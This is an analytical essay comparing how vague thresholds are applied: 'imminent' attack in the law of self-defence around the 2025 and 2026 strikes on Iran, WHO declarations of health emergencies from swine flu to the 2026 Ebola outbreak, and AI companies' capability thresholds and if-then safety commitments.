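Under Bethlehem's principles, a state need not know where an attack will come or exactly what form it will take, but it needs a "reasonable and objective basis" for thinking the attack imminent. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at Sheffield, notes in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025) that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted this approach. Critics replied that Bethlehem drew his principles largely from what powerful states say, in public or in private, and gave little weight to the practice of other states.

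### Close in time

The narrowest of the main readings that allow a state to strike first requires the attack to be about to happen. An attack at that stage often leaves signs, such as troops moving to a border or crews preparing missiles. Waiting for these signs leaves the most time for diplomacy and gives the defender better evidence of the other side's intentions. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) defends this reading mainly as a protection against abuse. If lawyers drop the requirement that the attack be close in time, states will make more honest mistakes about each other's intentions and will find it easier to pass off aggression as self-defence.

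A strong objection to making a state wait for the first strike is that a nuclear attack might come without warning and leave nobody able to respond. Tsagourias considers it indefensible for the law to make a state endure such a strike before it may defend itself. The objection is weaker against a rule that lets a state act once an attack is visibly close, though it still applies if the defender might not see the preparations. Opinio Juris concedes that a rule requiring an attack to be in progress may be too strict in an age of hypersonic weapons.

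### The last chance to act

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, proposed in 2003 that a state may strike when it has its last chance to stop an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur". His *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025) sets three conditions. The adversary must intend to attack and have the capability to do so, and the defender must be about to lose its last effective opportunity to stop the attack. If any of these is missing, the strike is "preventive" and unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it.

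A simple calculation shows why the last opportunity matters. Suppose that acting now costs 100 and removes a threat completely. If the defender waits, there is a probability of 0.2 that the threat matures, meaning that the adversary becomes ready to attack. Suppose also that the defender would see this happen and could still stop the attack, at a cost of 300. Then:

expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × 300 = 60

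Waiting is better, even though late action costs three times as much, because four times out of five the defender never has to act. Now suppose that later action is impossible and a mature threat causes a loss of 1,000:

expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × 1,000 = 200

Now it is better to act at once. The threat is equally likely in both cases and no closer in time in the second. The cases differ only in what the defender can still do after waiting.

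Real cases usually fall between these. Let q be the probability that the defender can still act later. If the loss is 1,000 when it cannot, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (300q + 1,000(1 − q)). This equals 100 when q is about 0.71. The defender should therefore wait if it thinks it has more than a 71% chance of being able to act later, and strike otherwise. Two governments could agree on every other number and reach opposite conclusions because one puts q at 0.6 and the other at 0.8.

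The calculation also depends on how effective acting now would be. If a strike only halves the probability, to 0.1, and nothing can be done later, the expected loss from acting is 100 plus 0.1 × 1,000, or 200, the same as from waiting. The strike on Osirak may well have been ineffective. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing led Iraq to start a secret and more determined weapons programme.

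Schmitt's test is much stricter than this arithmetic, which favours a strike when the probability of attack is 0.2 and there will be no later chance to act. The value of waiting explains why the law might take later opportunities into account, but not why the attack has to be almost certain. One reason for the stricter requirement is that the arithmetic counts only the defender's losses, and most of the people a mistaken strike kills will be on the other side.

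Opinio Juris objects that the last-chance test has no clear limits. In 2022 Schmitt applied the test to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and insisted that the adversary must have the capability to attack. In 2025 he thought it not unreasonable to extend that condition to a state likely to acquire a nuclear capability in the "near term". According to Opinio Juris, this leaves unclear whether "near term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition has to be. It adds that the test might have the odd effect of allowing a state without powerful bunker-busting bombs to strike earlier than the United States, because that state would lose its last opportunity sooner.

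There is also a dispute about how many governments accept the test. Opinio Juris counts at most four supporters: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. It contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 is "restrictive" and should not be reinterpreted. This is good evidence that the last-chance test is not settled law. But the ministers also condemned the doctrine of pre-emptive attack in general, so their statement also weighs against allowing strikes to stop attacks that are close in time.

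### Weighing probability and scale

Bethlehem's list leads to the most flexible of the three readings, in which closeness in time is only one factor. The best justification for this reading is the cost-loss rule that weather forecasters use. If a strike costs 100 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile when the probability of attack is above 10%. If the loss would be 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. It would be strange to require a state to be as sure of an attack that would destroy its cities as of a border raid before it could act. The Chatham House Principles, an earlier British effort that Tsagourias quotes, also include the gravity of the threatened attack and add the risk of misjudging the danger.

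But the 0.1% figure would permit a great many wars. A state that always struck at that probability would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. An orchard owner who protects the trees too often wastes only the orchard's money, but a government that strikes too readily mostly harms people who had no say. Suppose the strike in the first example also does 600 units of harm to the country attacked. Counting that harm raises the probability the government needs from 10% to 70%. Bethlehem's last factor includes harm to others, but the list has no guidance on how much weight to give it.

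It doesn't weight the other factors either. In JUSTICE, a contributor applied them to the June 2025 strikes and found in Israel's favour on the pattern of Iranian violence, the catastrophic harm a nuclear attack would do and the lack of any later opportunity to act that would cause less damage. A critic could use the same list to ask how probable an Iranian nuclear attack was, and whether the talks with Iran offered an alternative to force. Both can use the list to decide what to discuss, but it doesn't set how strong a case has to be.

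### June 2025

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, set out his government's case in the *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). He argued that Iran had sped up secret work on a weapon and was planning to destroy Israel. He described the operation both as a response to the threat of imminent Iranian attacks and as part of an ongoing armed conflict. Lawyers focused on his claim that this was the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

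This differs from Schmitt's test, which concerns the last opportunity to stop an attack. A state that has acquired a weapon may never use it. The last opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon is also the last opportunity to stop an attack only if the weapon would certainly lead to an attack, or if a nuclear-armed Iran would be too dangerous to strike when it prepared to attack.

The American *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) does not contain the word "imminent". The United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence, meaning the defence of another state, in this case Israel. It argued that assuming Iran would not use a nuclear device would be "catastrophically dangerous". Iran, in its own letter to the UN Security Council (2025), called the American claim "legally unfounded" and described the strikes as aggression.

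Much of the evidence was undisputed. Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon. American intelligence had found no decision to build one, though Iran held a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The three readings of "imminent" differ on what these facts must show.

| Reading | What Israel had to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Close in time | Iran was about to attack | Iran had no nuclear weapon to use |
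| Last chance | Iran was committed to an attack, was or soon would be able to carry it out, and would soon be beyond reach | No public proof of a commitment, and talks were due two days later |
| Weighing | The threat was grave and likely enough to outweigh the harm of a strike | Nobody had fixed how likely was enough |

Schmitt concluded that the strikes failed the traditional, close-in-time test but that the last-chance test could reasonably be argued either way. On Iran's intentions, he cited its leaders' repeated calls for Israel's destruction and argued that if they did not mean it, they, not Israel, should bear the risk of a misunderstanding. On opportunity, he thought Iran might assemble a weapon quickly and hide it underground, where Israel could no longer destroy it. The case for the strikes was weakest on diplomacy, because American and Iranian negotiators were to meet on 15 June,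 though Israel had concluded that Iran would never give up its programme.

Tsagourias went further and judged the strikes lawful under both a close-in-time and a contextual reading, though he found the contextual case more convincing. He quoted the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that Iran could have a weapon in "a matter of months, not years". That is evidence of how soon Iran could build a weapon, but not of when, or whether, it would attack, so it lends little support to the close-in-time argument.

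Most of the other lawyers in the debate thought the strikes unlawful. Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye reported, saw no reasonable argument that an Iranian attack was imminent or that force was the only way to stop one. Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, applied the last-chance test and found no concrete evidence that Iran's leaders were committed to a nuclear attack and no public evidence that the last opportunity had come. In Just Security, Adil Haque also considered the proxy attacks cited in Israel's letter and objected that Israel had not directed its force at the armed groups responsible.

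There were two disputes. Schmitt and Opinio Juris disagreed mainly about what the law required, so better intelligence would not have resolved their disagreement. Schmitt and Völkerrechtsblog could have argued about the last-chance test using evidence of Iran's plans and of how long Israel could have waited, though some of that evidence was secret. Tsagourias thinks it is wrong to dismiss a claim just because a government cannot publish its intelligence. That is fair, but outsiders then cannot check whether the claim is true.

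### The war that began in February 2026

The American explanations for the second war changed as it went on. According to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), by Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, President Trump asserted that Iran had been "going to attack first". Secretary of State Marco Rubio at one point suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from this. Rubio's version is a peculiar claim of self-defence, because the feared attack would have been a response to a strike by America's ally. DAWN (2026), a group that campaigns for democracy in the Middle East, reported that Pentagon officials had similarly told congressional staff that Iran was not planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked it first.

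In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the United States told the Security Council that any analysis of the threat's imminence must consider decades of Iranian conduct. It also called the fighting the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. Six weeks later, in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the legal adviser made the existing conflict the main argument. The adviser wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" because its conflict with Iran had never ended and it did not need to show a new imminent attack before each operation.

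If that is right, the argument about the meaning of "imminent" becomes irrelevant, but the dispute moves to when a conflict ends, which is also open to interpretation. Just Security replied that Trump had himself declared an "Official END" to the June 2025 war, and that the State Department had later listed it among the wars he had ended. It also accused the department of confusing two bodies of law. An incident as small as the capture of one soldier can create an armed conflict between two states, so that the rules protecting soldiers and civilians apply, but it does not determine which side had the right to use force. The objection is strong, because otherwise a minor clash could give a state lasting permission to attack.

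In a footnote, the adviser still argued that the last effective opportunity to protect a population from a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state obtains the weapon. According to Cohen and Shany, Israel appears to have believed that it had another last opportunity in February 2026. Two last opportunities in eight months look suspicious, but they need not be contradictory, since a strike that delays a programme can create a new opportunity later. One drawback of acting in June 2025 may therefore have been the need to act again.

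Cohen and Shany had not thought an attack was imminent in June 2025 either, but they had defended Israel's strikes as part of its response to ongoing attacks by Iran's proxies. By March 2026 they found this argument much harder to make, because ceasefires had reduced the fighting and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. They reported a broad consensus among international lawyers that the new war was unlawful. Even Schmitt and two colleagues, writing before the war began, had found no justification like the one he had considered for June 2025.

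Governments responded much more mildly. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand declined to judge whether it was legal, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners". Belgium's foreign minister accepted that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, France criticised it, and China and Russia condemned it. Cohen and Shany suggest that several Western governments treated the war as "illegal but legitimate", as many had treated NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. These governments had decided that the legal answer should not determine their response, rather than adopting a looser definition of "imminent".

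Iran has also invoked the Charter. L'Orient Today reported that its ambassador told the Security Council the strikes met none of the criteria for self-defence, while Iran claimed that right for its own response. *Iran Cites UN Self-Defence for Retaliatory Strikes on US* (2026) reports that after new American strikes in June 2026, Iran again invoked Article 51 and attacked American bases in the region. In November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that future risks alone do not justify self-defence, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026). A country that has already been bombed can defend the narrowest reading of self-defence without weakening its own claim. That reading does not excuse everything Iran did, since a response must also be necessary and proportionate and must not target civilians.

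### When an open term is worth its cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to judge whether the law should use a word like "imminent" or a more exact term. Kaplow compares a rule, such as a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, with a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", which a court applies after the drive.

Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to study the problem in advance, but less work to apply. Under a standard, drivers have to guess what a court will think, and the court then has to work it out. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose that writing a good rule takes 50 more units of work than writing a standard, and that each case takes 2 units under the rule and 10 under the standard. The rule saves 8 units per case, so it takes less work overall by the seventh case. If only three cases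 ever arise, the standard takes less. A standard is also better when cases differ so much that most of the work put into a detailed rule would be wasted.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare and varied. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in 2025 it attacked enrichment plants, missiles, commanders and scientists in Iran. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours a standard over a rule. A rule that allowed an attack on any state with uranium enriched to 60% would be easy to apply, but it would permit a war against a state that had no plans to build a bomb. It would also let a state with such plans enrich to 59% without becoming a lawful target.

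But Kaplow's comparison assumes that someone will eventually decide what the standard requires. Courts do this for drivers, and their decisions can gradually turn a vague standard into something close to a rule. They have done very little of this for "imminent". The ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The Security Council's judgement on Osirak was possible because the United States voted for it, and any permanent member can veto a resolution about its own war. In most cases the government that wants to strike applies the standard to itself, and nobody with authority reviews the result.

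People also cannot easily plan around a standard when they don't know how others will apply it. Iran could not know how much enrichment Israel would tolerate. That uncertainty might have made Iran more cautious, but it might also have made a finished weapon seem like the only reliable protection.

The vagueness of "imminent" mainly benefits states that can strike and are protected from the consequences. They can choose the reading that suits the case, rely on intelligence that others cannot see, and replace one argument with another, as the United States did in 2026. Their allies also benefit, because a disputed standard makes it easier to avoid saying whether a strike was lawful. States that are more likely to be attacked than to attack have good reason to prefer the literal text of Article 51, as the Non-Aligned Movement does. But a small state facing a real existential threat could be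 destroyed if it followed the literal rule, which is the best reason not to dismiss the looser readings as excuses for the powerful.

Critics of the war might also be too confident. In Just Security, one contributor complained that lawyers' certainty does not always match the complexity of the cases, and Julian Ku remarked that the law has hardened into "a formal binary" in which a strike is either lawful or unlawful. More categories would let lawyers distinguish a doubtful strike from naked aggression, but would leave open who decides which category a strike belongs in.

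The High-level Panel proposed keeping the imminence requirement for states acting alone and letting the Security Council judge more distant threats. This would give the open-ended judgement to someone other than the attacker, as Kaplow's argument requires. Cohen and Shany point out that the Council failed for years to deal with the threat from Iran, and they fear that states able to act alone will keep acting alone. Permanent members can veto the Council's resolutions, so the United States could have blocked any condemnation of its war, and Russia or China could have blocked any authorisation of it.

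## Declaring a health emergency when the experts are split

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. Governments that argue over whether an attack was "imminent" usually have no such official to decide for them. The legal definition of an international health emergency is about as open as "imminent", and the experts who advise the Director-General have split badly over it at least twice.

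### The definition and the decider

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, and amended them in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a "public health emergency of international concern", or PHEIC, as an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and could require a coordinated international response. The definition includes no minimum number of cases or deaths and no standard for how unusual an event has to be to count as extraordinary.

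The country with the outbreak makes the first assessment, using four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* requires notification in all circumstances for four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. The questions are vague too, but that matters less here because they trigger a notification to WHO, and a false alarm at this stage mostly wastes some officials' time. Even a mild disease can get a yes on the fourth question if other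 countries are likely to overreact to it.

Before declaring a public health emergency of international concern, the WHO Director-General consults the affected government. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts gives its views. Article 49 of the International Health Regulations leaves the final decision to the Director-General, so neither the affected government nor a majority of the experts can block a declaration. Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider, including the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic. The declaration comes with temporary recommendations to governments. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

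### Swine flu and the missing word "severe"

In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States. The Emergency Committee first met on 25 April, according to WHO, and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) the same day. A bitter argument followed over a separate scale, the six pandemic phases in WHO's influenza guidance.

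Phase 5 meant that the virus was causing sustained outbreaks in communities in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions. Phase 6, the top phase, meant that it was also causing them in at least one country in another region. Neither phase depended on how ill the virus made people. In May several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, asked WHO to consider severity before moving to phase 6. Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June, when WHO had counted 144 deaths and nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. She described the pandemic as moderate in severity.

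Until early May, a page on WHO's website described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase after a CNN reporter asked how it fitted the new outbreak. Some governments, including Britain in 2007, had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. The pandemic turned out milder than governments had feared, and they had large unused stocks left over. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated around six million people.

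Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused WHO of changing the definition so that companies could sell their vaccines. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs and vaccines, which WHO had not disclosed. WHO had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. Chan denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions, but outsiders could not check who had advised her.

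In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported that it had found no evidence of malfeasance. WHO had meant its definition of a pandemic to depend on spread alone, and the committee thought WHO had edited its website to match. But WHO had made the change without notice or explanation, and its reluctance to admit its part in the confusion made people more suspicious. The committee also criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret, called its pandemic phases needlessly complex, and wanted it to develop a measure of severity.

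WHO does not seem to have lowered the bar to trigger the contracts. They depended on phase 6, and the criteria for phase 6 had not included severity even before the website changed. But people who had read for years that pandemics kill enormous numbers could still reasonably feel that the word had changed its meaning. Peter Doshi argued in WHO's own *Bulletin* in 2011 that WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza, only the phases.

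This dispute was almost entirely about how to define a pandemic. By June 2009 few experts doubted that the virus was spreading in communities in several regions, and better surveillance would not have settled whether a fairly mild disease could be a pandemic. Severity was uncertain, but the phases did not measure it.

The contracts turned this gap into an expensive problem. Suppose a vaccination programme costs 100 units and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the virus is severe but only 40 if it is mild. Let p be the probability that it is severe. The programme is worth its cost if:

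1,000p + 40(1 − p) > 100

This holds when p is above about 6%. A government therefore needs an estimate of p, which the phase number does not provide. The best defence of the contracts is that flu vaccine takes months to make, so a government that waits for good evidence about severity may get its doses too late. A government could instead order early and keep the right to cancel. Britain's contract with the manufacturer Baxter included such a break clause, but its contract with GSK did not.

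### January 2020: too early to say

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when WHO knew of fewer than 600 cases, nearly all in China. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said the members split about evenly. Those against a declaration cited the small number of cases abroad and China's efforts to contain the virus. Several thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary" nature of a PHEIC, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan as director-general in 2017, did not declare an emergency.

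A week later there were nearly 8,000 cases, including 98 outside China, and the virus had passed from person to person in four other countries. The committee met again on 30 January, and almost all its members favoured declaring a PHEIC. Tedros declared one that day.

The members agreed within days, once they had evidence that the virus could spread in other countries, which suggests that they had disagreed mainly about probability. But they also disagreed about the definition. The Regulations require only a *risk* to other states through international spread, so a member who wanted to see local transmission abroad first was asking for more than the Regulations do. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, which reviewed the response for WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

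The panel also found that many governments did little in the weeks after the declaration. On 11 March, Tedros called Covid-19 a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the Regulations at the time. WHO had formally declared the emergency almost six weeks earlier, but many people remember 11 March as the day it raised the alarm.

### July 2022: nine against, six for

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, had circulated in parts of Africa for decades before it began spreading widely elsewhere in May 2022. Most of the new cases were among men who have sex with men. In June, when WHO knew of about 3,000 cases in 47 countries, the Emergency Committee advised against declaring a PHEIC, though a few members disagreed. When the committee met again on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and members opposed a declaration by nine to six.

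Two days later, Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. He explained that the virus had spread rapidly to many countries that had not seen it before, that the outbreak met the three legal criteria, and that the evidence left many unknowns. WHO rated the risk as moderate globally and high in Europe.

WHO also published the arguments on both sides. They were of three kinds.

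| What was in dispute | For a declaration | Against a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| How the outbreak would develop (probability) | Cases were rising, reports probably missed many, and the virus might establish itself permanently | Some countries showed early signs of levelling off, and there was little spread beyond the group most affected |
| What counts as an emergency (definition) | The outbreak met the legal criteria | Most illness was mild, and WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed since June |
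| What a declaration would do | It would raise awareness and help mobilise a response | It could increase stigma and create unnecessary demand for vaccine |

The last row concerns the consequences of declaring an emergency, rather than the likelihood or meaning of one. A member could have accepted that the outbreak met every legal criterion and still have opposed a declaration because of its likely effects on gay men in countries that criminalise homosexuality. That concern is serious, but the test under the Regulations is whether an event constitutes a PHEIC, not whether calling it one would help. A simple count of members also combines these different reasons, and a separate vote on each criterion might have produced a different result.

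Based on the definition's wording alone, Tedros had the better case. The definition does not mention severity, and a disease that had reached 75 countries clearly posed a risk to other states. A critic could still deny that an outbreak with few deaths was "extraordinary". Cases had grown more than fivefold since June, yet most of the committee remained unconvinced, which suggests that new evidence was not going to settle the matter soon.

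Cases peaked in August 2022 and then fell. Vaccination and changes in behaviour probably contributed to the decline, and the declaration was meant to encourage both, so the decline doesn't show that the nine were right.

### A second tier

Since 19 September 2025 the Regulations have had a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It must first be a PHEIC, caused by a disease that passes between people or from animals to people. It must also meet four further conditions:

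- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society

This definition addresses part of the complaint from 2009. Spread alone is no longer enough, and a mild infection would probably fail the second or third condition. The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to act before hospitals are full. They also leave room for disputes about probability, because nobody has fixed how high the risk must be. The amendments did not create the level below a PHEIC that the committee had wanted in January 2020.

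The new text applies to 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The other 14 have not necessarily all rejected it, since four countries that had refused an earlier set of amendments were on a later timetable. The United States and Italy rejected the text in July 2025. The announcement from the US health department, HHS, quoted Congressman Tom Tiffany's complaint that health policy should not be "dictated by unelected globalists". That overstates the Director-General's power, because recommendations remain non-binding at both levels. By contrast, the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* said the amendments would not affect sovereignty.

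### Ebola, May 2026

Tedros made the first declaration under the amended Regulations on 17 May 2026, for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He made it before the Emergency Committee had met, which WHO (2026) described as another first. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

Only ten cases had been confirmed, eight in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Uganda's capital, Kampala. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons for each part of the legal definition of a health emergency. The event was extraordinary partly because the outbreak was probably much larger than the confirmed count. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, 246 more cases were suspected, and clusters of people were dying in several districts. This species of the virus also had no approved vaccine or treatment. The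 disease had crossed a border, since both patients in Kampala had travelled from Congo. Governments needed to coordinate to find out how far it had spread.

Some experts had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait in January 2020, but here it was a reason to act. The evidence supported acting, because if most early samples are positive, testers have probably found only part of the outbreak.

WHO had been much slower with earlier Ebola outbreaks. Chan didn't declare an emergency over the West African outbreak until August 2014, after more than 900 deaths. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. The committee on a later outbreak in eastern Congo advised against a declaration three times, in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. After the third meeting, its acting chair said there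 was little to gain from declaring an emergency and potentially a lot to lose. CIDRAP's *WHO declares public health emergency over DRC Ebola* reported that the committee changed its advice that July, days after a case appeared in Goma, a city of about two million on the Rwandan border. Naming a decider therefore doesn't guarantee a fast decision, since the Director-General was herself slow to convene the committee in 2014.

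Acting before the committee met also raised a legal question. Article 12 lets the Director-General declare an emergency once the affected governments agree, and then ask the committee about recommendations. But it also requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice when deciding whether there is an emergency, and on 17 May the committee had not yet given any. The committee agreed two days later, so the missing advice did no harm in practice. If it had disagreed, WHO would have had to defend an emergency that its own experts rejected, as it did in 2022, but this time without having heard them first.

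Tedros also ruled out a pandemic emergency. The May statement gave no reason, but the likely one is that the disease had not spread widely within several countries. He reached the same conclusion in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but no recent ones. The outbreak was killing nearly half of its confirmed patients but remained concentrated in one country. A single scale based on spread would have ranked it far below the 2009 flu, which had spread almost everywhere but was usually mild. Tedros extended the PHEIC in November, and Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases a week later.

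The early declaration did not stop the outbreak. The virus had been circulating before anyone detected it, and fighting in the region kept health workers away from patients. Nobody can tell from this one case how much worse the outbreak would have been with a later declaration.

### Keeping the alarm cheap

In 2014, 2019 and 2022, people resisted a declaration partly because of what they expected it to lead to. Under the cost-loss rule, these consequences can greatly change how probable danger must be before a declaration is worth making. Suppose a declaration alone costs 1 unit and, by starting surveillance and research early, prevents a loss of 50 if the outbreak is dangerous. It is worth making when the probability of danger is above 1/50, or 2%. If every declaration also leads to border closures that cost 20 and prevent nothing, the probability has to be above 21/50, or 42%. An expert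 who puts the probability at 10% should support a declaration in the first case and oppose it in the second.

In 2026, WHO tried to declare an emergency without prompting travel and trade restrictions. Its May declaration advised every country against closing its borders or restricting travel and trade, with WHO arguing that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and so make the disease more likely to spread. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) then set recommendations according to each country's level of risk. Congo and Uganda were to trace contacts and screen departing travellers, their neighbours were to prepare laboratories and response teams, and countries further away were mainly to inform travellers and be ready to detect cases. The committee did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. Governments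 can ignore such advice, as many did when they restricted travel in early 2020, so WHO can reduce the harm a declaration causes but cannot fully control it.

WHO had made a similar change to its influenza phases. Its 2013 guidance separated the global phases from national decisions, so that each government would assess its own risk before acting. A contract that took effect automatically at the top phase would go against that advice.

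The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, partly restores the link. Under its text, participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their output of relevant vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. A future Director-General deciding whether to declare a pandemic emergency may therefore also be deciding where millions of doses go. This link is easier to justify than the one in 2009, because the new definition includes overwhelmed health systems and social disruption as well as spread. But it gives governments and companies a reason to argue about the definition when the next case is borderline.

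## AI companies' capability thresholds

An AI company writes its own definition of a dangerous model, runs most of the tests itself and decides whether the model meets the definition. It also pays for the protections if the model does. By contrast, WHO's Director-General applies a definition of a health emergency that governments wrote.

### If-then commitments

Most of these company rules follow a pattern called the *if-then commitment*, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. (Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.) Such a commitment specifies a capability and the protections that a model with that capability needs. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays deployment, or development itself, until they are.

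Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could offer such a model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting this advice. It would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it. A second paper that December sketched other capabilities that might serve as triggers.

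The idea is attractive because people can agree to it while disagreeing about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the protections next year, and someone who thinks such models will never arrive expects the promise to require little more than some testing. This makes disputes about probability much less contentious, but it doesn't help with disputes about definitions, because both people still have to agree on what a "substantial chance" is.

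Capability thresholds also need a test. Ideally, testers would ask determined novices to build the weapon in a laboratory with the model's help, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as laboratory work with a harmless substitute or written questions about biology. Karnofsky suggests developers leave a safety margin by acting once these easier tests indicate that the capability is near, as OpenAI later did with its canary thresholds.

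AI companies quickly adopted capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Of twelve published company policies, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

### Limits on ability and limits on harm

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, with *risk thresholds*, which limit how much expected harm it may add. An example of a risk threshold would be a rule that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

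Risk thresholds are arguably better founded than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to limit. Two companies might have equally capable models, one sold to the public and the other kept inside the company. A capability threshold treats the models alike, although the first is more dangerous. However, risk is much harder to estimate than capability.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 10 expected deaths a year. It guesses that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most:

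10 / (20 × 10,000) = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

If there are really two such groups, the limit is 1 in 2,000, and if there are 200, it is 1 in 200,000. No trial with a few hundred volunteers could detect any of these differences.

Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The negotiators of the Iran deal also worked back from the outcome they wanted, but they could calculate the connection, whereas an AI company has to guess at most of it. (Computing power, which some governments use as a trigger, is easier still to measure and even further from the harm.)

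### What the three companies wrote

The table summarises Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower threshold | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "High": give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
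| Biology, upper threshold | Replace the scarce experts now needed to develop novel weapons | "Critical": enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | None |
| Cyberattacks | None | "High": remove the bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks; "Critical": break into hardened targets without human help | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
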